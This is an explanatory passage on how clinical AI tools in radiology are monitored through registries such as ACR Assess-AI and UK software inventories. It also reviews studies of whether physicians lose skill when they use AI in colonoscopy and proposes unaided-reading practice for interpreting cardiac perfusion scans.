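A registry can reveal problems too rare for one hospital to notice. The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, which collects AI results and radiology reports from participating hospitals. An LLM extracts the diagnosis from each report, and the registry measures how often that diagnosis matches the AI result. Hospitals can compare their figures with those of others that use AI for the same purpose, then investigate their own mismatches.

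Assess-AI should be good at detecting a sudden change after a new scanner or software version. But it uses the physician's report as the standard, so it can't detect errors that physicians and the AI share. It also doesn't yet cover heart scans. Its published list of uses includes brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and breast density, but nothing in nuclear cardiology.

Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that only four health systems were fully live in Assess-AI at the time, with dozens more preparing to join. The ACR's recognition program, ARCH-AI, had 22 systems with 965 facilities.

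In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists keeps a registry that shows which hospitals use which tools, so that a hospital with a problem can find others to ask. Since October 2024, British regulations have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionizing radiation, including SPECT and PET. The inventory must include the software's current version and installation dates. Without it, a hospital may not know which patients a faulty version affected, but it doesn't measure the software's accuracy.

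### Whether physicians lose skill

Physicians who use AI every day might become worse at reading without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI marks possible polyps on the live video.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study that raised concern about doctors' unassisted work after AI is introduced. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before their centers introduced it and some in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The study was retrospective and not randomized, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

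A newer and larger study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors prospectively through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

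| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their odds of finding a polyp without it were about the same afterwards as before (odds ratio 1.03, 95 percent interval 0.79 to 1.34), in an analysis that allowed for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. They had not lost skill or clearly learned anything lasting. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

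The Norwegian study is stronger because it was prospective and followed the same doctors through all three phases, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Each doctor also performed only about 70 to 310 colonoscopies with AI. AI didn't raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may have relied on it too little to lose anything.

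Some evidence suggests that AI can help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better quality measures among doctors who had trained with AI when they later worked without it, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

These results apply only loosely to MPI. A colonoscopist must steer the instrument and spot a polyp before it leaves the screen, whereas a physician reading a perfusion scan can look at the same slices for as long as she likes. The skill most at risk in MPI is probably judging whether a dim area of the heart wall reflects disease or attenuation. Specialists who have practiced this for decades are unlikely to lose it in a few months. Trainees are a greater worry, because those who always see the classifier's answer first may never acquire the skill.

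A locked initial read is a good remedy because it makes the physician practice on every scan. It also lets the laboratory compare her unaided accuracy from year to year, though a decline could mean that she has become less careful because she knows the AI result is coming, not that she has become less skilled. To tell the two apart, the laboratory needs her to read some scans for which no AI result will follow.

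Each physician could practice by reading 20 past scans every three months without AI, then seeing the angiograms and discussing the errors with colleagues. The set should include scans that the classifier got wrong, so that physicians also practice overruling it. Reading current patients' scans without AI one day a month would also work, but those patients would get slightly worse service if the tool improves accuracy. Trainees should read a fixed number of scans unaided before they get access to the classifier.

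This practice also makes it easier to suspend the classifier. If the physicians can no longer read confidently without it, the laboratory will be tempted to keep it running even when it is faulty.
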